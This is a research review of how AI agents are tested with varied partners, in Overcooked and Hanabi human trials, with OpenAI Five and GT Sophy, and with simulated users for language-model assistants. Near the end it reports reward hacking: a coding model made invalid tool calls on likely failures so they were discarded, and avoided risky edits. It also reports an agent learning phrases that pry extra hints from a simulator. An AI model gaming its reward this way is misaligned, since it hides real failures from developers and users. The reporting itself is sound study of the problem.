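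Training against this partner would fail too, just as training with a cook who never moves fails in Forced Coordination. Researchers therefore have to restrict what the adversary can do, and each restriction changes what the test measures.

One option is to require that some agent could do well with the partner. ZSC-Eval keeps the game's reward in each partner's objective, limits its other preferences and removes partners that cannot deliver soup even with their best response. This excludes a partner that always blocks the counter, but not necessarily one that cooperates only after a secret signal. *ROTATE* is stricter and requires that its generated partners also be able to do well from states reached with other cooks. But real people sometimes get in the way, and a test that allows only competent partners may leave them out.

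Another option is to use only partners that behave like people, as Knott and colleagues did in training. The test then depends on how accurately the model captures human behaviour. If the model never leaves a kitchen cluttered, an adversary limited to the model's behaviour will not do so either.

A tester can also let the partner be disruptive for a limited time. Suppose a good pair delivers a soup every 20 steps and earns 400 points in 400 steps. If the partner blocks the delivery counter for 40 steps, a capable cooperator might miss two deliveries and still earn 360. A fragile one might freeze and finish with 100. The 260-point difference measures the fragile agent's failure, because the partner's interference accounts for the 40 points that both lose. Knott and colleagues draw a similar distinction in their tests. In one, the partner blocks an ingredient dispenser, but the agent can pass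 the test by picking up the same ingredient from a counter.

Tests can also search for difficult situations instead of difficult partners. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that searches, without training an adversary, for settings in which an agent does badly. In a kitchen, such a search might vary where the cooks stand and what is on the counters. Testers would still need to check that a capable pair could recover, since no pair could succeed in a kitchen with no route to the pot.

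Measuring a cooperator against the best achievable return solves much of the fairness problem, but researchers have to estimate that return. In practice, they train an approximate best response for each partner, which takes a lot of compute and may play badly. If the true best return is 300 but the trained response earns only 150, a cooperator that earns 150 gets a perfect score.

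## Trials with human partners

People can learn an agent's habits and work around them, which most simulated partners cannot do. Scores in human trials therefore depend partly on how well the participants adapt, so researchers usually also ask participants what they thought of their partners. The table lists five of the Overcooked trials that have compared newer training methods since the 60-person trial of 2019.

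| Trial | People | Kitchens | Games per person | Opinions collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | 114 | All five standard kitchens | 20 | Preference between two partners, after every second game |
| Yu and colleagues | 60 | Five, with 12 people in each | 24, after a period of free play | Ranking of four agents |
| Liang and colleagues | 80 | Counter Circuit and a version with two recipes | At least one with each of nine agents | Ratings after each game |
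| Jha and colleagues | 80 | Counter Circuit and Coordination Ring, with 40 people in each | Several | Seven ratings after each game |
| Zhang and colleagues | 73 | The same two, with each person in one | 6 | Seven ratings after each game |

### Fictitious Co-Play with 114 people

Strouse and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. Each person played four one-minute games in every kitchen, with a different agent each time. Two of the five agents used Fictitious Co-Play, one of them without the earlier, less skilled versions of its training partners. Of the other three, one had trained by self-play, one with a cloned human model, and one in a population of 32 agents that learned together.

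Participants earned 10 cents for each soup. The average bonus was $6.74, which is about 67 soups in 20 games, or between three and four a minute.

Teams with the full Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent (p < .001 for each comparison). The test statistics and the number of games imply that its lead was roughly half a between-game standard deviation over the clone-trained agent and about 0.8 over the self-play agent.

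The largest difference was between the two Fictitious Co-Play agents, at nearly one standard deviation (t = 14.4). This is the trial's most direct evidence about coverage, because only the agents' training partners differed. The full population was also three times as large, but size alone is unlikely to explain the result, since a wider range of skill seems to matter more than a larger number of experts. In simulation, a cooperator trained with 12 policies (four agents and their earlier versions) delivered 8.4 soups with the human proxy, while one trained with 32 fully trained agents delivered 4.7.

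Adding more independently trained agents raised deliveries with the proxy to 10.6 at 32 agents, but only to 10.8 at 128. The researchers did not test these other population sizes with people.

Participants also preferred the full agent to each of the others, though its advantage over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = .047). They preferred the clone-trained agent to the one from the jointly trained population (p = .003), even though the two did not differ significantly in soups delivered.

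Recordings of the games suggest why the full agent did well. It used both pots almost equally, as people did, while the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more of its time moving than the others in every kitchen except Forced Coordination, which suggests people blocked it less often. One participant wrote that some partners seemed to know to move around them, while others got stuck until the participant moved.

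### Sampled partners and human recordings

Liang and colleagues tested whether GAMMA's generated partners prepare an agent for people better than the populations they are generated from. Participants played one-minute games with nine agents in random order. For each source of partners, the table compares the average scores of agents trained directly with that source and agents trained with partners that GAMMA generated from it.

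| Source of partners | Counter Circuit: direct | Counter Circuit: GAMMA | Two recipes: direct | Two recipes: GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| Maximum entropy | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Recorded human games | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| Maximum entropy, adapted with human games | – | 91 | – | 93 |

GAMMA raised the average score in seven of the eight direct comparisons, and six of those gains were statistically significant. The gain for the maximum entropy population in Counter Circuit was not significant (p = .64). The agent adapted with human games had the highest score in both kitchens, but in the two-recipe kitchen its lead over the ordinary clone-trained agent was not significant (p = .43).

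The published margins of error look too small. If each soup was worth the usual 20 points, 80 single games with an average score of 26.24 would have a standard error of at least 1.03, even with the least possible variation between teams, but the paper gives 0.96. The analysis therefore seems to include several results from each person. If it treated them as independent, p-values as small as 10⁻⁶⁹ overstate the certainty. A difference as large as 26 against 58 would probably remain significant in a more cautious analysis, but some of the smaller ones might not.

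The results also conflict with those of Strouse and colleagues, who found that Fictitious Co-Play did better with people than training with a cloned model. In the trial by Liang and colleagues, the clone-trained agent scored about twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent in both kitchens. Both trials used Counter Circuit, so the choice of kitchen cannot fully explain the difference. Liang and colleagues used eight self-play agents and their earlier versions, while Strouse and colleagues used 32 agents and their earlier versions. The teams also used different networks and learning algorithms.

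Participants mostly rated higher-scoring agents more favourably, but they rated CoMeDi's agent highly in Counter Circuit, where its score ranked seventh of nine. In the two-recipe kitchen, they rated the clone-trained agent, which scored 85, less favourably than its GAMMA counterpart, which scored 78. One participant was pleased that a GAMMA agent began leaving onions on the counter after the participant had done so. Others described the ordinary Fictitious Co-Play agent as illogical or inconsistent. The researchers suggest that people had led it into states it had not encountered in training, though the comments alone are not enough to confirm this.

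### Two trials of training across kitchens

Jha and colleagues gave their Cross-Environment Cooperation agent a harder test by pairing it with people in two kitchens where it had never trained. It had trained by self-play across generated kitchens, whereas the ordinary self-play, Fictitious Co-Play and E3T agents had trained in the test kitchens. The researchers also tested a version of their agent with extra training in the kitchen used for the game. Each game lasted 200 steps, and a session took about half an hour.

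Both cross-environment agents scored higher with people than agents trained with ordinary self-play or Fictitious Co-Play. The difference between Cross-Environment Cooperation and Fictitious Co-Play was significant (p < .001). E3T, whose training partner makes random moves, scored highest.

Participants nevertheless preferred the cross-environment agents. Across the seven questions, they rated the version with extra training above both Fictitious Co-Play and E3T (p < .01 for each). They found the original version the most adaptable and least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it lowered the score by giving way to people even when they played badly.

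Participants' answers to the seven rating questions were strongly related (Cronbach's alpha was 0.874, where values near 1 mean that the items move together), so the ratings are not seven separate findings. A participant who liked an agent probably rated it well on most questions.

Zhang and colleagues then tested Cross-Environment Co-Play, which varies both partners and kitchens in training, with participants aged 19 to 72 (median 28.5). After a tutorial, each participant played one 200-step game with each of six agents, in random order. The other five agents were Cross-Environment Cooperation, Fictitious Co-Play, maximum entropy, CoMeDi and PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner.

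The new agent earned a significantly higher average return than each of the other five. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way. The researchers show the scores in a chart and report significance levels, so it is clearer which agent did best than by how much. The trial did not include E3T, which scored highest with people in Jha and colleagues' trial, so it is unclear whether the new method would beat it.

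The agent's network also predicted people's next movements better than chance, and its predictions were more accurate in higher-scoring games. This correlation does not show that better predictions improved teamwork, because skilled players may simply be easier to predict. The classifier that identified early, middle and late versions of simulated partners could also extract the network's estimate of a person's skill. People it classed as late versions reported the most experience of Overcooked, although the classes matched reported experience only loosely.

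### A learned and a rule-based partner in Hanabi

Teams' scores and people's opinions of their partners differed more sharply in Hanabi. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had people play with two agents without telling them which was which. One agent had trained with Other-Play, a form of self-play that discourages arbitrary conventions, and the other, SmartBot, followed rules written by a programmer.

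The researchers found no statistically significant difference in score between teams with SmartBot and teams with the learned agent. But participants favoured SmartBot on nearly every question about teamwork, trust and how understandable the partner was, and they generally viewed the learned agent negatively. Partners in Hanabi have to explain themselves through their hints and plays, so an agent can make a reasonable move that baffles its teammate.

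Hanabi scores vary widely with the deal and the player, so one agent may have been better even though the study found no significant difference in scores. The study also does not test whether varied training partners help, since neither agent had trained with a population of them. It does show that an agent can do well in cross-play, where Other-Play had greatly improved on ordinary self-play, and still not be a partner people want.

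### How people make up for an agent's faults

Yu and colleagues' trial contains a clear example of people compensating for an agent. In the Coordination Ring kitchen, participants complained most about being blocked. The Fictitious Co-Play and Trajectory Diversity agents often picked up a plate and waited beside a pot, and would not move when a person needed to get past. Only the hidden-utility agent could make way, yet all four agents had similar average scores there.

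The researchers attribute the similar scores to the teams having little room left to improve. But people can also protect a score by stepping aside or taking the longer route. For example, a person might earn 60 points a minute alone, 100 with a flexible partner, and 80 with a stubborn partner they have learned to walk around. The team with the stubborn agent scores 20% lower, although the person has done all the adapting. It would help to compare these scores with what the same people earn beside an agent that stands still. In Forced Coordination that score would be zero, so people are less able to mask an agent's faults there.

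People also improve during a session. In Liang and colleagues' trial, scores rose with the number of games played, and about half the participants described themselves as new to Overcooked. Having participants play with the agents in random order stops this improvement from favouring one agent on average, but habits can still carry over. Someone who has just learned to keep out of an inflexible agent's way may keep doing so with a flexible one, which then has less chance to show that it can adapt.

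The speed of play also affects the results. Yu and colleagues inserted seven idle steps before each of the agent's actions, because people in their earlier studies disliked very fast partners and could contribute little to the score. A slower agent gives a person more influence over the result and more time to notice and avoid its mistakes. Strouse and colleagues ran their games at five steps a second and did not report such a delay, so scores from the two trials are hard to compare directly.

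People may not prefer the agent they score highest with, because the score doesn't measure how much effort or irritation playing with it involves. An efficient agent may make most of the soup itself while ignoring what the person is trying to do. One participant in Liang and colleagues' trial complained that a clone-trained agent did everything alone, overlooked the onions the participant had put out and got in the way. An agent that always gives way may be pleasant to play with but still leave a finished soup in the pot.

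Yu and colleagues collected helpfulness rankings separately from scores. Participants first played freely for as long as they liked, then ranked the agents by how helpful they were. The researchers then asked them to score as many points as possible. Free play gave participants a chance to try odd strategies before the goal of scoring points encouraged them to settle for whatever worked with the agent they had. Participants strongly preferred the hidden-utility agent in four of the five kitchens, including Asymmetric Advantages, where its score was no better than the others'. In Coordination Ring, they ranked the maximum entropy agent above the hidden-utility agent.

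### Do results in simulation carry over to people?

The best method in simulation was often also the best with people, but the exceptions are large enough to matter.

| Trial | Result in simulation | Result with people |
|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | Fictitious Co-Play scored highest with the human proxy | Fictitious Co-Play scored highest |
| Yu and colleagues, Counter Circuit | Hidden-utility and maximum entropy scored 107 and 110 with the proxies | Hidden-utility led by about 155 to 134 |
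| Liang and colleagues, Counter Circuit | GAMMA adapted with human games finished no higher than the clone-trained agent with the proxy | It led by 91 to 54 |
| Jha and colleagues | Cross-Environment Cooperation beat E3T in cross-play | E3T scored higher |
| Zhang and colleagues | Cross-Environment Co-Play scored highest in cross-play and with the proxies | Cross-Environment Co-Play scored highest |

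Differences between agents sometimes shrink and sometimes grow when people replace simulated partners. They shrank in the 2019 trial and in the Asymmetric Advantages layout of Yu and colleagues' trial, where the hidden-utility agent was about 15 points ahead of Fictitious Co-Play with the proxies but not clearly ahead with people. In Counter Circuit, however, Yu and colleagues found a gap of about one soup per game that appeared with people but not with the proxies. Liang and colleagues also report larger gains from GAMMA with people than with the proxy.

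Differences between the kitchens may explain part of this pattern. In Asymmetric Advantages, people can keep working alone whatever the agent does, but in Counter Circuit, passing onions across the counter takes both players. The hidden-utility agent passed onions to people more often than the other agents. Testing an agent with a proxy that seldom tries to pass onions will not show whether the agent can receive them.

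People's preferences can also affect whether a trial reveals differences between agents. In Yu and colleagues' Distant Tomato kitchen, the hidden-utility agent added a tomato to a part-filled tomato soup 1.41 times per game on average, while the other three agents never did. When people chose to cook onion soup, all four agents scored between 325 and 344, so a trial with only those people would have missed the difference. In Many Orders, a kitchen with three pots and three recipes, the hidden-utility agent and its human partners averaged 383 points, while the other teams averaged between 317 and 324. The other agents tended to ignore the middle pot, even when people tried to use it.

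In nearly every trial, the researchers' new method did best on their main measures. This is partly expected, since teams publish methods that work. But the conflicting results for Fictitious Co-Play show how much an older method's score depends on who trains it. In the strongest test, an independent team would collect the best trained agents from several laboratories and have the same people play with all of them.

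### How well human proxies represent people

Yu and colleagues checked the proxies, which were cloned from recorded human games, by comparing their games with those recordings in three kitchens. For each game, they measured what share of the onions one player put in the pots and what share of the soups that player delivered. A player who did all the serving would be near one end of the scale, and two players who shared every job would be near the middle. The proxies' games covered only a narrow part of the human range.

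Cloning tends to blend players' styles. If half of the recorded players always serve the soup and half always leave it to their partner, a single clone may learn to serve about half the time. It can predict average human play fairly well without resembling any individual player.

Many of the proxies also come from very little human play. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games per kitchen and split them between a training partner and the test proxy. Zhang and colleagues built their test proxies from five recordings in each of four kitchens and three in Forced Coordination. These recordings were longer than a normal game, but so few cannot cover the habits of many people.

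ZSC-Eval's comparison with 145 people points to the same weakness, since hidden-utility training was ranked third in Counter Circuit by the proxies but first by people. Proxies are less reliable for choosing between two good agents, but they are still useful for finding gross failures. For example, they correctly indicated that removing the less skilled partners would hurt Fictitious Co-Play.

The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, or AH2AC2 (Dizdarevic, Hammond and colleagues, 2025), tries to build better proxies for Hanabi with far more data, drawn from more than 147,000 games between people. The researchers first trained clones to imitate the recorded play, then improved them by reinforcement learning while penalising them for drifting too far from human choices. The second step is meant to stop a small mistake from leading a clone into a position that is rare in the recordings,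 where clones often play badly.

Other researchers can test their agents with these proxies only through a controlled online service, so they cannot train an agent directly against the test. The challenge also provides 3,079 human games for training, a deliberately small number. In two-player games, off-belief learning, which uses no human data, did better with the proxies than the methods that learned from these games, so having some human games is evidently not enough if the training method cannot use them well.

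Even with more data, the proxies may play quite differently from beginners, because the recordings come from people who play Hanabi online with other people, and many of them know established conventions. The proxies also do not adapt to an agent over a series of games, as a person might. A trial of the same agents with human partners would show whether the proxy-based rankings are correct.

### What short trials can miss

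Most of these sessions lasted about half an hour, with only a minute or so per game. That is enough time to notice that an agent blocks a corridor, but not to show whether a person would come to trust the agent, tire of it or invent a new strategy over several weeks. Participants who earn money for each soup may also tolerate a partner they would switch off at home.

All five teams relied on volunteers or paid online participants, and their samples leave out many possible users. Jha and colleagues accepted only fluent English speakers, which they note could affect how people played and how they judged the agents. Yu and colleagues' volunteers were all between 18 and 30, and over 90% had never played Overcooked.

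Results from one or two kitchens can also mislead. In an earlier round of Liang and colleagues' trial, one version of the human-adapted agent would have looked like their best if they had tested only in Counter Circuit, where it scored 92 with people. It scored only 34 in the two-recipe kitchen. The researchers had fewer human recordings for that kitchen, and the model that generated training partners had probably fitted them too closely.

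Small trials are least informative about rare behaviour. If one person in a hundred plays in a way that makes an agent fail, a group of 73 has a 48% chance of including no such person. For a kitchen tested with 12 participants, the chance is 89%.

The agents vary as well. Zhang and colleagues trained eight copies of each agent from different random seeds and gave each participant one at random. If one copy in eight had a serious flaw, and 5% of people played in a way that triggered it, the flaw would appear in one game out of 160, and a trial with 73 people would miss it 63% of the time. If it did appear, it would show up as a single low score, which researchers could easily attribute to a beginner playing badly.

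## Agents used by the public

Far more people can use an agent once it is public than during a trial, and the developers do not choose how those people behave. Some will try to make the agent fail. An early, well-documented case of public use is OpenAI Five, which tens of thousands of people played with or against over four days in April 2019.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base and each player controls one hero with its own abilities. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner, Brockman and colleagues trained the agent by self-play for ten months, with copies of one network controlling all five heroes on a team. The opponent was the latest version of the network in 80% of training games and an older version in the rest. The researchers also randomised the heroes in each game and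 the items those heroes bought, because they thought the agent needed varied games to cope with human strategies.

OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* describes how people beat an earlier, less well-prepared bot for one-against-one games. A player called Pajkatt beat one version by baiting it into a fight and then healing himself with items, including a magic wand. The bot was usually good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played an opponent who had a wand so early. Later, at an event in 2017, players played over 1,000 games against the bot and could use any means they liked. One trick that worked was to draw the game's computer-controlled creeps into a chase each time new ones appeared, until dozens were following the player.

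OpenAI opened OpenAI Five to the public five days after the agent beat the reigning world champions, and said it did not know how far clever strategies would work against the agent. OpenAI Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them, losing 42. The wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes before play had begun. Without those games, the agent won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%.

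This is strong evidence that an agent trained through self-play with some added variety can play well against strangers in a competitive game. But the rules limited what the strangers could try. The agent supported only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, and the developers removed items that let a player control several units at once.

The losses were not spread evenly. Berner and colleagues count 29 winning teams. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games and three others won three in a row. These figures cannot all be right, because they would leave only 23 of the 42 wins for the other 25 teams. If one team did win ten, luck is not a plausible explanation, because a team with the average 0.6% chance of winning each game would have less than one chance in a billion of winning ten out of 100.

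GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win won 24% of their games, but this is weaker evidence of repeatable success. The figure implies that these teams played about 175 games in total, or six per team, and a team that won one of six games by luck would have a win rate of 17%.

The repeat winners may have found a weakness, or they may have been very good players. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* identifies the first team to win as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, which suggests ordinary skill accounts for some of the bots' losses. The Go attacks were easier to interpret because the attacker lost to amateurs but still beat KataGo. Researchers could run a similar test here by teaching the winners' tactics to average players and seeing whether they also won.

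People also played alongside OpenAI Five. Packt Hub quotes OpenAI's total of 35,466 cooperative games, nearly five times the number of competitive ones. The agent had trained only with copies of itself as teammates, and OpenAI was "very surprised" by how well it played with people. This result is hard to compare with the failures of self-play in Overcooked, because the number of games does not show how much better those teams would have done with an agent trained for human teammates.

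### GT Sophy

Sony's racing agent, GT Sophy, is a clearer case of developers choosing training opponents with people in mind. In *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning*, Wurman, Barrett and colleagues (2022) describe how they trained it for Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic PlayStation game. They tested it in team races against four of the world's best players, so the results are little evidence of how it would drive among beginners.

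Plain self-play did not prepare the racing agent well enough to race people. A person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would. An agent that has raced only copies of itself has not learned to allow for this, so it hits the car in front and is penalized. In racing, unlike in Go, one driver's mistake can harm the driver behind. In this respect racing, though competitive, resembles the cooperative games in which self-play agents fail.

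The researchers therefore used a mix of agents from earlier experiments and the game's own, slower computer drivers as opponents. To check this choice, they also trained agents with narrower mixes and entered them in four-against-four races. Agents trained only with the game's drivers were too aggressive and caused more questionable collisions. Those trained with an aggressive opponent were less competitive. These comparisons are better evidence about the choice of opponents than the races with people, because the researchers deliberately varied the training opponents.

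Training against a mix of opponents can still leave out important situations. In racing, a driver can gain speed by following closely in another car's slipstream, where there is less air resistance, and then pull out to overtake. An agent can practice this only when an opponent is in the right place on a long straight, which may not happen at all in a race. If the opponent always drives on the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a person can block it by driving on the left.

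With advice from a retired competitive player, the team picked out the situations likely to decide a race on each track. They started training runs from varied versions of those situations, with simple scripted drivers that kept to a chosen path. For Sarthe, the fastest track, they also saved the moments just before the agent lost control in tests and used them as new starting points. Gessler and colleagues similarly added states in Overcooked, although the racing team chose many of its states by hand.

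The agent could lose a skill between one round of training and the next, so training had to keep covering each situation. The agent learned from random samples of stored experience, and some samples contained too little of a given situation. The researchers fixed the share of each situation in every sample, which made the skills more stable.

The human team beat GT Sophy by 86 points to 70 in the first event, in July 2021, and lost the October rematch by 104 to 52. Between the events, Wurman and colleagues improved the opponents that GT Sophy trained against, but they also changed the training programme, enlarged the network and adjusted its inputs and rewards. It is therefore unclear from the two scores how much of the improvement came from better opponents.

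The start at Sarthe was still difficult in October. Eight copies of GT Sophy could get through the first tight bends fairly smoothly, but starts with human drivers were always chaotic. The team used a separate policy for the first 2,100 metres. Even so, the GT Sophy car that started in front collided with a human driver's car, slid off the track and dropped to last place before recovering to win.

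### Why simulated users are too much alike

An assistant built on a language model needs a conversation partner to train with, which is harder to supply than practice opponents in a racing game. Developers often have a second language model play the user, giving it a goal such as returning a pair of shoes. This model writes the user's messages, and the assistant learns from the reward it gets for the conversation.

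The models that play users are usually assistants, trained to be helpful and clear. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reviews evidence that such models use the same assistant-like language even when prompted with different personas. A thousand simulated customers may therefore have different goals but describe them in much the same way. Adding more simulated customers does not help if the model never produces the missing types, as in the calculation of unseen partner types.

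In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users. Both groups played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, with the same agent. The table compares the people with users simulated by one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o.

| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
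| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite language | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Simulated customers also tended to give their details all at once. A person might open by asking for help with a return and giving a first name, while a simulator might give a full name, email address, order number and date. An agent that always receives these details has little need to learn to ask for them.

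The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It had a higher success rate with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. Its success rate was lower with four models built specially to imitate people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions, not to realism.

An automatic check scored each conversation by comparing the final database with the expected one, but people considered 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. The 14-point gap therefore measures the difference in how often the agent passed the check with each kind of user, and only roughly reflects the difference in how often it gave people what they wanted.

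### Which people the simulator represents

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar comparison on shopping tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Changing only the model that simulated the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%, so a developer could mistake a more cooperative simulator for a better agent.

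Some tasks were harder for the agent with simulated users than with people, and others were easier. The researchers chose 18 tasks, sorted by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. The agent succeeded with US participants 30.8% of the time on tasks it had failed in all five runs, and 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three.

Some of this difference would appear even if simulated and real users behaved identically. An agent with a 20% chance of succeeding at a task will fail it five times in a row about a third of the time, so a group of tasks chosen for five failures will usually have a higher success rate when retried with any user. Running the same tasks again with simulated users would show how much of the gap comes from differences between simulated and real users.

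The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty (p < .001). Among people aged 55 and over, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with AAVE speakers, though there were only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group. The simulated results also predicted the agent's success less accurately for AAVE speakers. A single simulated customer cannot match both groups when the agent's success rates with them differ this much.

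Both studies show that simulated users differ from people and can give misleading test scores, but neither tested whether training with simulated users makes an assistant worse with people. To find out, researchers have to change the simulator and keep the rest of the training the same.

### Training with different simulated users

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users, all based on the same language model. In the simplest version, the researchers prompted the model to act as a user with a given goal. Another version began with a real person's opening message, and a third added personas, such as an impatient user. For the last version, they trained the model on messages people had sent to ChatGPT models, so that it learned to write like those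 people.

The table shows how often each trained assistant beat the starting assistant on real user requests, and its average score out of 100 with three simulated users. None of the assistants had trained with the simulated user in the last column, which the researchers built from a later set of human messages. Scores are comparable only within a column.

| Simulated user in training | Wins against starting assistant | Score with simple role-player | Score with user trained on human messages | Score with new user trained on human messages |
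|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting assistant) | – | 68.5 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| Simple role-player | 55.4% | 88.5 | 72.9 | 73.0 |
| With real opening message | 59.9% | 87.6 | 78.2 | 74.7 |
| With personas | 61.3% | 87.6 | 80.3 | 76.8 |
| Trained on human messages | 68.4% | 88.7 | 82.5 | 82.8 |

All four trained assistants look equally good with the simple role-player, but they are nearly ten points apart with the new, more human-like user. Testing an assistant with the kind of user it trained with can hide a weakness, much as a self-play score does in Hanabi. The gap also grows as conversations with the new user go on, perhaps because each awkward reply takes the assistant further from anything it has practised.

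Suh and colleagues then asked 283 people to write something, such as a blog post, with two of the assistants side by side. People preferred the assistant trained with the simple role-player to the starting one in 50.6% of comparisons, no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the human-like user to the starting one in 58.1% of comparisons, and to the one trained with the role-player in 57.3%. This test is a useful check on the results in the table, which may have favoured the human-like user because the real requests came from the same collection as the human messages.

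The choice of simulated user clearly caused the difference, but the experiment does not show which qualities of the human-like user mattered, since it was probably both more varied and more realistic. Larger models were no better at role-playing users, but among models trained on human messages, larger ones made better simulated users. The choice of simulated user made no significant difference for maths and coding requests, presumably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on the conversation.

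### Attempts to diversify simulated users

Variety in wording may help by itself. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares agents trained with a simulated user whose replies were nearly fixed to agents trained with one whose replies were more random. Performance deteriorated with the nearly fixed replies but not with the more random ones. The paper warns that an agent can learn phrases that get extra hints from one particular model, which raises its reward without making it better at the task.

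Adding personas by hand is less dependable. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on the differences they had found and tested it with one model on 50 tasks. Some of the model's habits became more like people's, but its overall match with people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) reports better results from an automated search for personas, which rewarded both resemblance to real customers and coverage of their behaviour. In 239 conversations with people, agents trained with these personas had a 23.4% higher task success rate than the baseline and took 45.2% fewer unwanted actions. These results are more direct evidence for broader coverage than tests with other simulators, although the search also made the personas more realistic.

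In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on human conversations and rewarded it for 13 difficult habits, including hiding its goal, changing its requirements and refusing to clarify. Agents trained with it scored higher with all nine unfamiliar simulated users than agents trained with GPT-5.5 playing the user, averaging 29.5 against 26.1. This is good evidence that the benefit carries over to other simulators, but such results need checking with people.

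Training with ordinary simulated users sometimes works. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a system called UserRL that used them to train a mid-sized model until it outperformed commercial models, and reports that tests with people confirmed the result. Suh and colleagues' role-player may have failed partly because of the task, the small assistant or the way they rewarded it.

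### Learning from real users

Some developers train their agents with real users instead of simulated ones. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor does this with Composer, its coding model. They consider the user the hardest part of the setting to simulate. Cursor releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it for faults. The cycle takes about five hours.

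In an A/B test with live users, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Replies also became 10.3% faster, so users may have been responding partly to speed.

Public use also exposed faults in the reward. The developers had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a file reader. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a bad score. It also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Training with real users removes the mismatch between simulated and real people, but an agent can still learn the wrong behavior from their responses.

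### Rare behaviour and exploits

Large numbers of games are most useful for finding rare failures. OpenAI Five lost about one game in 173, and GamesBeat reports that people needed 459 games to get their first win.

The failure rate from exploits is harder to estimate, because people can copy them. Suppose one user in 10,000 would think of a trick that makes an agent fail. A trial with 100 people has about a 1% chance of including one of these users, but a million users would include about 100 of them. If one of them publishes the trick and 1% of users try it, the number of people using it rises to 10,000, although the agent has not changed. A failure rate measured in the first week of public use may therefore be far below the rate in the second.

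Public records are also incomplete. In the OpenAI Five matches, human teams abandoned 44% of the games counted as their losses, so nobody knows what they might have tried later. Users who find an assistant frustrating may stop using it, which makes the remaining users look easier to serve. A company that then trains the assistant on data from the remaining users will learn least about those who left.

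It is hard to learn from public use why an agent succeeded or failed. Everyone who played OpenAI Five met an agent with the same training history, so the matches cannot show how much it gained from training against older versions of itself or with randomised items. To measure the effect of partners or opponents, developers would have to train two agents that differ only in whom they trained with or against, then assign users to them at random. Cursor already compares versions on live users, but a public test of partner variety would need enough users to include those who behave in rare ways, and enough time for users to learn the agents' habits.
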